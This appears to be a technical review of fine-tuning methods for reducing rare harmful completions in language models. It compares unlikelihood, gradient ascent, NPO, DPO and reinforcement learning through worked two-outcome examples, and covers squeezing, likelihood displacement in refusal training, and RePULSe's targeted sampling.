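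Penalising every token of a bad reply also penalises its commas and common words. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, met this problem when they trained models to avoid careless mathematical reasoning. The unlikelihood push is strongest on tokens the model predicts with near certainty, and in flawed reasoning many of those are punctuation. They therefore penalise a token only if the model assigns it a higher probability when told to reason badly, and they replace the loss with the bounded function $1/(2-p)$. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on model size. These changes protect tokens the model predicts confidently, but they would make harmful text that is already unlikely harder to remove. At small $p$, the new function's push is only about $p/4$, even before any reduction from the token filter.

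### Reaching text after a harmful opening

Unlikelihood training helps with harmful completions mainly because it trains the model's predictions after a harmful opening, which training on refusals leaves largely unchanged. When a harmful completion is used as a negative example, the loss applies at every token, including those after the opening.

In the four-completion example from the first section, the model agreed with probability 0.01 and then gave the dangerous content with probability 0.6. The unlikelihood push is 60 times as strong after the agreement as at the opening. If we treat each step as its own two-outcome model, cutting the 0.6 to 0.03 takes a $t$ of about 18. Cutting the 0.01 by the same factor of 20 would reduce harm equally, but takes a $t$ of about 480, even when training uses both refusals and the penalty.

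Positive-only training can have this benefit too, because it comes from the data. The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, which place a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer, train the model in the same contexts without penalising anything. In the two-outcome model, they would reduce the 0.6 at the same speed. Unlikelihood is more useful when the developer has harmful completions but no good text to put in their place.

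### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on a bad completion, so training minimises $\log p$ instead of $-\log p$. Each step lowers an unwanted token's logit by $\eta(1-p_c)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta p_i$. The decrease in the unwanted token's logit therefore approaches its maximum, $\eta$, as the token becomes rare.

The gap between the two logits in the two-outcome model now grows at rate $2(1-m)$, which is nearly constant for small $m$. The equation for the harmful mass becomes

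$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -2m(1-m)^2$$

and the decline is exponential. Going from 10% to 0.01% takes a $t$ of about 3.6, compared with 5,000 for positive-only training. Each further tenfold cut adds only about 1.15, so one in a million takes 5.9.

The unlikelihood gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $p_c/(1-p_c)$, so both penalties move the logits in the same direction. But when $p_c$ is one in 10,000, unlikelihood moves them about 10,000 times less.

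The objective that produces this speed has no lower bound. As $p$ approaches zero, $\log p$ goes to minus infinity, so the optimiser can always improve the objective by suppressing the same text further. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gradient explosion, because the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$. That description is somewhat misleading for a softmax model, where the derivative with respect to any one logit never exceeds 1. The push on the logits is bounded, but it never stops. Since the model computes every answer from the same weights, a push that continues long after the bad text is gone will damage other text.

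That damage shows up in machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular facts or skills from trained models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model kept repeating the word "always". This output got a perfect score for forgetting on the standard automated measures because it contained nothing of the original answer. A harmfulness judge would probably pass it as well, so a low harmful mass after gradient ascent means little unless someone also checks that the model still works. A common repair is to train on normal data at the same time. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, used a tunable mixture of forget data and constructed normal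 data, which beat plain gradient ascent on every measure they used.

### The squeezing effect

Here is one gradient-ascent step, with a learning rate of 1, against the least likely token in the four-token example used earlier.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.637 | +0.637 | 0.742 |
| Second | 0.202 | +0.202 | 0.152 |
| Third | 0.142 | +0.142 | 0.101 |
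| Fourth (suppressed) | 0.019 | −0.981 | 0.004 |

The suppressed token lost 0.015 in probability, but the top token gained 0.105. The other 0.091 (the figures are rounded) came from the second and third tokens, which the step did not target. Their logits rose, but the top token's logit rose more, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the same step targets the second token instead, the top token gains 0.178, about four fifths of it from the second token. When the rare token was suppressed, it supplied only one seventh of the top token's gain.

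Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. For a model that makes a single softmax decision, they prove that the suppressed option always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains. They also report that likely options tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose, and that the effect tends to be stronger when the model's predictions are already concentrated on a few options and when the suppressed option was unlikely to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this last point for gradient ascent in general.

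They looked for the effect while training language models with a preference loss, which includes a negative gradient. Nearly every kind of answer they tracked became less likely. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position, given the preferred answer up to that point, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of its own training answers by only 40. The preference loss also has a positive term, so this result does not isolate the effect of the negative gradient.

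Whether squeezing reduces harm depends on which option is most likely. Suppose the first token in the table begins a refusal and the other three begin harmful answers. The step then cuts the harmful mass from 0.363 to 0.258, and most of that reduction comes from harmful options that were not in the training data. A safety-trained model is in roughly this situation at the start of an answer, where a refusal is by far the most likely opening. The model could also become less likely to give other safe replies, such as a partial answer or a clarifying question.

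Suppose instead that the first and fourth tokens begin two wordings of the same harmful content, while the second and third begin refusals. The same step then raises the total probability of the harmful tokens from 0.656 to 0.747, because it suppresses a rare wording but shifts probability from the refusals to a common harmful wording. This is more likely after a harmful opening, where the model's top prediction is often to continue it.

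Li, Wang and colleagues found the same kind of shift in unlearning. They used negative preference optimization, a milder relative of gradient ascent described below, to make a model forget which language an invented author writes in. The average measures looked good, and the original sentence had a probability of 0.06 in their example. But the model now answered "She mainly writes in English," which gives the same fact in fewer words.

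*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes from such results that completely suppressing a target must move probability to nearby outputs, some of which will mean the same thing, because softmax can only displace probability. The probability does have to go somewhere, but where it goes depends on the model, because it goes mainly to outputs that were already likely. A model asked for a fact it knows has many likely ways to state it and often no competing answer, so the probability tends to move to paraphrases. If a model already refuses a request 99% of the time, most of the probability taken from a harmful completion should go to refusals.

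One way to counter squeezing is to penalise the outputs that would gain the probability. Li, Wang and colleagues do this in two ways. One method spreads the penalty at each position over the target token and the model's current most likely tokens. The other samples high-confidence answers from the model and adds them to the set to be forgotten. Both did better than earlier methods on three benchmarks, including WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. In safety training, a judge would need to sort the samples first, since a model's most confident answer to a harmful request may be a refusal.

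Ren and Sutherland instead began by training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when the negative gradient began. Other answers then lost probability more slowly, and after four epochs of preference training, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the baseline's in 69% of comparisons. Using this method on harmful completions would require first training the model to produce them.

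### Penalties that fade more slowly

A penalty can sit between unlikelihood, which fades in proportion to $p$, and gradient ascent, which does not fade at all. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced the best-known compromise, usually shortened to NPO. It starts from a preference loss and drops the preferred answer. If $r$ is the bad completion's current probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training, the loss is

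$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and falls towards zero as the completion becomes rarer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) credits this weighting with preventing the collapse seen in gradient ascent. For any finite $\beta$ the loss has a lower bound, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes, and the formula shows that the bound is zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent, according to *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which itself uses a $\beta$ of 0.9.

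Reinforcement learning has the same problem. REINFORCE, one of its simplest algorithms, multiplies the gradient of a completion's log-probability by a reward. With a reward of −1, this is gradient ascent. This causes problems when the completions come from an older version of the model, because training keeps pushing down text that the current model would no longer write. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) multiply each negative update by the ratio of the completion's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. If a bad completion had probability 0.1 when sampled and has 0.01 now, its update is multiplied by 0.1. Good completions keep their full weight however unlikely they are. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded if the weight on bad completions can fall to zero, and unbounded if that weight has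 any positive minimum.

RIFT, short for reward-informed fine-tuning, keeps the ordinary loss on good completions and replaces $\log p$ with $p$ on bad ones, so the penalty stays between zero and the size of the negative reward. Liu and colleagues chose this penalty because its derivative with respect to $p$ is constant. But its derivative with respect to the logits is $p(1-p)$, so as $p$ approaches zero, the push fades about as fast as unlikelihood's.

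All these penalties are gradient ascent with different weights, so we can compare their speed in the two-outcome model. The table shows how much training each penalty needs when applied alone at full strength, starting from a harmful mass of 10%. For NPO and the tapered update, the reference probability is also 10%.

| Penalty | Weight on the gradient-ascent step | $t$ to reach 0.01% | $t$ to reach one in a million |
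|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.9$ | $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ | 141 | about 8,800 |
| Tapered update | $r$, at most 1 | 500 | about 50,000 |
| Unlikelihood | $p/(1-p)$ | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |
| RIFT | $p$ | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

A loss can have a lower bound only if its push weakens as the probability falls, but the push can weaken slowly. In this model, NPO with a small $\beta$ has a bounded loss and still lowers the probability almost as fast as gradient ascent.

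The comparison is less clear for real completions because the ratio $r$ applies to a whole text, whose log-probability can easily fall by 50 during training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on that text would then be about 0.013, so further training would barely lower its probability. If a paraphrase has taken over that probability, as in the example of the author who writes in English, the total probability of harmful text may have barely changed. RIFT's penalty, as its formula is written, can be weak from the start because it uses the probability of the complete answer. For a 200-token answer, that probability is often below one in a billion, and at that level the penalty has almost no gradient.

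### Training on bad examples alone

If the training loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, it isn't obvious that training moves the model in any consistent direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested this with a method they call endpoint probing. They let a training run finish and had the final model answer held-out prompts, and they call these answers the endpoints. At each checkpoint saved during the run, they then calculated the dot product of the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on the endpoints. A positive score means that the current update would make the endpoints more likely, so it moves the model towards its eventual answers. Gradients add, so the method can also score the positive and negative parts of a mixed loss separately.

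The researchers ran NPO on TOFU with two Llama 3.2 models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters, for 70 steps and probed every 10. The average scores were positive throughout, so training that specified only what to avoid was consistently steering the models towards particular answers. The squeezing effect would predict this if the most likely alternatives stay the same during the run. The positive scores could be partly expected, because the endpoints come from the same run and any steady drift would tend to score above zero. But training does not always produce positive scores. When the researchers probed two reinforcement-learning methods, the total scores stayed near zero, and the negative part of the loss pushed away from the endpoints.

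The score does not measure the quality of the endpoints, so a run that converged steadily on paraphrases of the forbidden answer could also score above zero. Wang and colleagues also warn against extending the result to losses that combine good and bad examples, where they found that the role of the negative part varied with the method and stage of training.

### The case for using only good examples

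Le Roux and colleagues try to make negative examples safe to use, but they also give a clear argument for leaving them out. Removing the bad completions leaves a bounded objective, and they describe methods of this kind as stable for that reason. With positive-only training, the model also learns quickly from good completions to which it currently assigns low probability, and the updates do not depend on noisy probability ratios. Training for too long may waste computing power or cause overfitting, but no term in the loss keeps falling without limit as a probability is pushed down.

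Their experiments support the claim about stability. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its solutions were degenerate. Training on only the correct solutions was stable.

Positive-only training was also substantially less accurate than the tapered method, which used incorrect solutions too. When Le Roux and colleagues varied the weight on correct solutions, accuracy peaked at about 10% to 20% and dropped markedly above half. They argue that positive-only training keeps the model close to whatever produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before someone has to sample new completions.

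Liu and colleagues report similar gains. On seven mathematics benchmarks, RIFT raised the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B to 48.7%, compared with 45.8% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which discards the incorrect solutions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.0% and 25.6%. The comparison is confounded, however, because they trained the rejection-sampling models with a learning rate five times as high. Rejection sampling raised the smaller model's accuracy only from 22.5% to 25.6%, possibly because that rate suited it badly.

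Wrong answers to mathematics problems are a favourable case for penalties that fade with probability, because they are common. In RIFT's training data for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a third of the sampled solutions to one problem set were incorrect, as were two thirds of those to the other. At such rates, a weight proportional to $p$ is still large on a single decision. If the total probability of harmful completions were one in 10,000, the weight would be thousands of times smaller. With eight samples per prompt, the number Liu and colleagues drew, fewer than one prompt in a thousand would produce a harmful completion.

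## Do preference losses remove harmful mass or move it?

A preference loss widens the gap in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected completion, which can make a harmful completion rare much faster than positive-only training does. But the gap can also widen while both completions become less likely. The probability they lose then goes to completions outside the pair, which may be better or worse than the two in it.

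### How DPO and ORPO work

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known preference loss, in 2023. Until then, developers usually trained a reward model on people's choices between answers and then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores. DPO skips the reward model. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise the derivation. The reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the log of its current probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another is then $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives

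$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred completion and $y^-$ the rejected one. As in NPO, the reference is usually the starting model, so $\Delta$ is the number of nats by which the gap has widened. It starts at zero, where the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693.

The gradient, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes it, has two parts with the same weight:

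$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -c\,\big[\nabla \log p(y^+) - \nabla \log p(y^-)\big], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The first part is an ordinary supervised step on the preferred answer, and the second is a gradient-ascent step against the rejected one. In a single softmax decision, each part also moves the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, but these movements cancel, leaving only $+c$ on the preferred logit and $-c$ on the rejected one, however rare the rejected answer is.

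In the two-outcome model, the gap therefore grows at rate $2c$, and the training needed to widen it by $\Delta$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\Delta + \frac{e^{\beta\Delta}-1}{\beta}\right)$$

Cutting the harmful mass from 10% to 0.01% raises the log-odds of the good completion from 2.20 to 9.21, so $\Delta$ is 7.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $t$ is (7.01 + 10.16)/0.2, or about 86, compared with 5,000 for positive-only training. Cutting the mass to one in a million takes 168 instead of 500,000. Gradient ascent needs only 3.6 to reach 0.01%, and much of the difference comes from the small starting weight of $\beta/2 = 0.05$. A learning rate 20 times as high would cut 86 to 4.3, which matches NPO with this $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fade sooner, and with $\beta = 1$ the same reduction takes about 559.

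ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which Hong and colleagues proposed after their OPT-350M pilot, needs no reference model. It adds a preference term to the supervised loss on the preferred answer:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from having tiny odds just because of their length. The gradient of the second term contains the factor $1/(1 + \text{odds}(y^+)/\text{odds}(y^-))$, which approaches zero as the rejected answer becomes unlikely.

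If the two-outcome model's completions are single tokens, the preference term's push on the gap shrinks with the square of the harmful mass, faster than the supervised push. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the setting Hong and colleagues used for Phi-2, the preference term reduces the 5,000 by less than 2, so ORPO is almost the same as positive-only training. The push fades much more slowly for long texts. A 200-token rejected answer with an average token probability of 0.3 has a total probability of about $10^{-105}$. If the preferred answer's average is 0.4, the factor that scales the preference term's push is still 0.39.

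### What a third completion changes

With only two completions, any probability that one loses goes to the other. Suppose a prompt has three: a preferred refusal with probability 60%, a rejected refusal with 39%, and a harmful answer with 1%. If the three logits can move independently, DPO raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. When $\Delta$ reaches 2, the preferred refusal has 91.4%, the rejected one 8.0% and the harmful answer 0.56%.

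A real network computes its logits from shared internal values. In the simplest case, one number $h$ measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing. The rejected refusal is firmer than the preferred one, so raising $h$ by 1 adds 2 to the rejected refusal's logit, adds 1 to the preferred refusal's and subtracts 1 from the harmful answer's. If training can change only $h$, it can favour the preferred refusal over the rejected one only by lowering $h$.

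| Fall in $h$ (equal to $\Delta$) | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal | Harmful answer | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 0.598 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.4% | 87% | 0.554 |

The loss falls at every step even as the harmful answer gains probability. At $\Delta = 2$, the harmful mass is 0.56% in one version of the example and 46% in the other, but the loss is 0.598 in both, so a developer could not tell them apart from the loss alone.

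### Why similar pairs cause displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement, which they define as training that lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

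Earlier explanations relied on limited model capacity, long answers or large datasets, so Razin and colleagues ran an experiment with none of the three. They asked each model whether it would say a given statement, with one-token answers such as "Yes" or "Never". After supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded any run in which the loss rose.

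| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

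The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell partway through training but ended about 0.84 higher than it began. The opposite answer also rose early. In all eight stable OLMo-1B runs, "Yes" had gained probability by step 5, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, the largest gains were all in forms of "no", mainly ones with a leading space. The final displacement is therefore largely benign, but stopping after five steps would have left a much worse model.

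Razin and colleagues explain the effect by the geometry of the network. The last layer stores a vector for each token, called its unembedding, and computes the token's logit as the inner product of that vector and the model's internal state, called the hidden embedding. If $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding along $W_+ - W_-$, so the other tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point in that direction. In the three-completion example, the unembeddings are the numbers 1, 2 and −1, and the harmful answer gains because $-1 \times (1-2)$ is positive. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the difference vector has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it, so most of the movement does little to make "No" itself more likely.

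This mechanism differs from the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland had suggested as the cause. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, DPO on one prompt with one-token answers can never lower the preferred answer's probability, because the positive part of the gradient offsets the squeezing from the negative part. Luo and colleagues nevertheless treat the two mechanisms as one phenomenon. Their theory also assumes fixed embeddings and analyses the positive and negative updates separately, so it describes squeezing but cannot by itself explain why a preferred answer becomes less likely under full DPO.

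For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer to get a vector $S_+$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $S_-$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_+, S_- \rangle - \lVert S_+ \rVert^2$$

If $S_+$ is (3, 1) and $S_-$ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3, which predicts displacement. If $S_-$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and the preferred answer should be less prone to displacement.

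The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Neither the number of edits between the preferred and rejected answers nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted these drops. The raw score depends on length because almost all the inner products are positive and a longer rejected answer contributes more of them. The researchers therefore used a length-corrected version for safety training.

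### When training on refusals made models refuse less

The same problem appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both had the same label. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

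After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. If every non-refusal counts as harmful, Llama's average harmful mass at temperature 0.7 rose from 25.6% to 66.6%. The data contained no pairs in which a non-refusal was preferred to a refusal, and the training did not aim to make the models more helpful.

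The researchers compared two remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. The second added a supervised loss on the preferred answer, which adds an upward push on its log-probability at every step. They also trained on "gold" pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, drawn from a varied set of models and labelled by humans.

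| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma / Llama (nats) | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 / −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO plus supervised term | +20.2 / +28.6 | no fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 / −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 / +24.9 | no fall |

Filtering led to more refusals than the supervised term did, even though the preferred answers still became far less likely. The probability they lost must have gone mainly to other refusals, so this displacement was benign. The supervised term kept the specific preferred answers in the data more likely but did less for refusals as a whole. A developer who judged these methods by the likelihood of the preferred answers would have wrongly chosen the supervised term.

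The comparison has some weaknesses. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, so one pass over them involves far fewer updates, which may have limited the damage. Fewer updates can't explain why refusals rose, though, and keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well. When more than 15% were kept, refusals fell again. The gold run also used a learning rate one fifth as high as the others, so its better result may not come from the data alone.

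Later results suggest that the size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. Luo and colleagues repeated the Gemma-2B-IT experiment with one fifth the learning rate and half the batch size. DPO lowered refusals on the training requests from 80.5% to 77.0%, compared with a fall to 54.8% in Razin and colleagues' experiment. On held-out requests, refusals fell from 72.3% to 70.8%, which matches a change from 47 to 46 out of 65.

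Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in instruction following, since DPO has improved many models at it, and they do not claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. The harm probably depends on how many good responses a prompt has. A maths problem may have only a few correct answers, so almost any probability that leaves them goes to a wrong one. A dangerous request has many acceptable refusals, so moving probability among them does no harm. But if the pair consists of two similar refusals, the difference between them may point away from refusing altogether, as in the example with $h$.

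### Attempts to reduce displacement

Luo and colleagues change the optimiser instead of the data, using sharpness-aware minimization. This method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original point. It favours solutions where small changes in the weights affect the loss less. Their version moves only the output layer when computing that gradient and adds about 2–3% to training time. In the refusal experiment, it raised the refusal rate on held-out requests from 70.8% with DPO to 75.4%. Filtering half the pairs by CHES score gave 78.5%, and combining the two methods gave 87.7%. With 65 held-out requests, the optimiser alone adds only three refusals over DPO, but the combination adds eleven and is also best on the larger training set, at 93.2%.

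Other recent methods constrain the probabilities directly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that displacement occurs because the loss does not account for unseen answers, and adds a term that keeps the total probability of each pair roughly constant. In the three-completion example, this would hold the two refusals at a combined 99%, which would stop the harmful answer from growing but leave it at 1%. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that take images as well as text, acts mostly on the rejected answer and keeps the preferred answer's probability steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to take both probabilities to zero, and tries to fix this by changing the measure of distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches for weight changes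 that raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected answer's at the same time.

Filtering also discards data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but uses them for supervised fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, this gave better alignment scores than adding a supervised term to DPO. The approach is attractive for pairs of nearly identical refusals, because the preferred refusal is still a good demonstration even if the comparison is misleading.

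The usefulness of DPO's negative part may also depend on the stage of training. Wang and colleagues applied their endpoint probing to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B during DPO on UltraFeedback. On new prompts similar to the training data, the positive part moved Pythia towards its final answers and the negative part had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset, the positive part moved Pythia towards its final answers early in training while the negative part opposed this movement, and later the two swapped roles. Removing the opposing part at either stage lowered the win rate, which suggests it was a useful restraint.

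Wang and colleagues then gave the positive part weight $2(1-\lambda)$ and the negative part weight $2\lambda$, and raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training. This schedule beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. These experiments measured helpfulness, but if safety data behaved the same way, the late negative updates would matter most for dangerous requests missing from the data. However, the positive part has no weight by the end of training, so it no longer protects against squeezing.

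### Harms outside the preference set

Even without displacement, a preference loss acts directly only on the completions in its pairs. Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request harmfully in two unrelated ways, each with probability 0.5%, and only the first appears as a rejected completion in the data. Removing the first completely would still leave a harmful mass of about 0.5%, unless training also lowered the probability of the second. As with NPO, the weight on the pair also shrinks once the gap between its completions is wide, even if the second harmful answer is still as likely as before.

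Removing harmful mass with pairs sampled from the model itself gets harder as the model becomes safer, because its samples rarely include a harmful answer. Nearly all the pairs then contain two harmless answers, usually two refusals, the kind of pair that caused displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Using harmful answers written by people or other models avoids that shortage, but the model being trained may give those exact texts almost no probability. Lowering that probability would then remove almost no harmful mass directly, so any benefit would depend on training also lowering the probability of the harmful answers the model would actually write.

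## Why does reinforcement learning stop reducing rare harm, and can targeted sampling restart it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own completions, so as the model becomes safer, there are fewer harmful completions to penalise. In the two-outcome model, the probability of a harmful completion then falls about as slowly as under positive-only fine-tuning. One remedy is to train a second model to find the harmful completions that the first rarely writes.

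### The policy gradient

The developer samples several completions $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a reward model gives each one a score $r$. The basic update, called the policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

$$(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The baseline $b$ is often the average reward of the other completions sampled for the same prompt. Completions that beat the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that this lowers a bad completion's probability directly only if the model samples that completion. Otherwise its probability falls only as a side effect of other updates, as in positive-only fine-tuning.

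Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average update for a single softmax decision. Each logit changes by $\eta\, p_i (r_i - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. Suppose the good completion in the two-outcome model earns 1 and the harmful one earns 0. The average reward is then $1-m$, the gap between the logits grows at rate $2m(1-m)$, and

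$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -2m^2(1-m)^2$$

Reducing the harmful mass from 10% to 0.01% takes $t = 5{,}002$, compared with $4{,}999$ for positive-only training. Multiplying the rewards by ten would divide the required $t$ by ten, but the harmful mass would still fall as $1/t$.

Learning is slow even without sampling noise. Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ updates shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. They also show that an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, makes convergence exponentially fast but changes the end point. Each completion's probability becomes proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau$ is the size of the bonus. With a reward gap of 1, the harmful mass would settle at about 0.005% for $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.67% for $\tau = 0.2$.

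### What happens when every sample is safe

When the probability of a harmful completion is one in 10,000, harmful samples account for 99.99% of the expected update. With only a few samples per prompt, nearly every batch contains none. In the two-outcome model, all the rewards for the prompt are then equal, so each matches its baseline and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Real reward models give different scores to different safe answers, but the training signal then mostly reflects which safe answer scores best.

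*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a more general result. The expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its rewards is small, whether the average reward is high or low. The same holds for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the two-outcome model, the gap grows at twice the variance of the reward, so it grows just as slowly for a prompt with a harmful mass of 99.99% as for one with 0.01%. Under positive-only training, the gap grows at rate $2m$, where $m$ is the harmful mass, so it would grow quickly for the 99.99% prompt.

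A prompt whose completions all score alike contributes very little to the gradient compared with other prompts. The Adam optimiser doesn't correct this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's contribution.

### How RePULSe finds rare bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues designed a method called RePULSe to keep harmful completions in the training samples. It begins by defining a target distribution that favours low reward:

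$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

The factor $p(y \mid x)$ keeps the target on text the model might plausibly write, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates it on the lowest-reward text among those possibilities. Suppose the model gives the harmful completion a probability of 0.01%, with the same rewards of 1 for the good completion and 0 for the harmful one. With $\beta = 10$, the good completion's weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the harmful completion gets 69% of the target's probability.

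Nobody can sample from this target directly, because that would require scoring every possible text. RePULSe instead trains a second language model, called the proposal model, to imitate the target. The proposal model can start as a copy of the first model. Its training objective penalises it for missing parts of the target, so that it learns to produce many kinds of bad output rather than only one kind. Importance weights then correct for the mismatch between the proposal model and the target.

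Both models learn together. At each step, the proposal model writes a set of completions and learns from them, and the main model writes a set of its own. The main model then moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[(r-b)\nabla \log p\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\nabla \log p\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is gradient ascent against completions from the target. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent over unlikelihood because unlikelihood's gradient shrinks on rare tokens.

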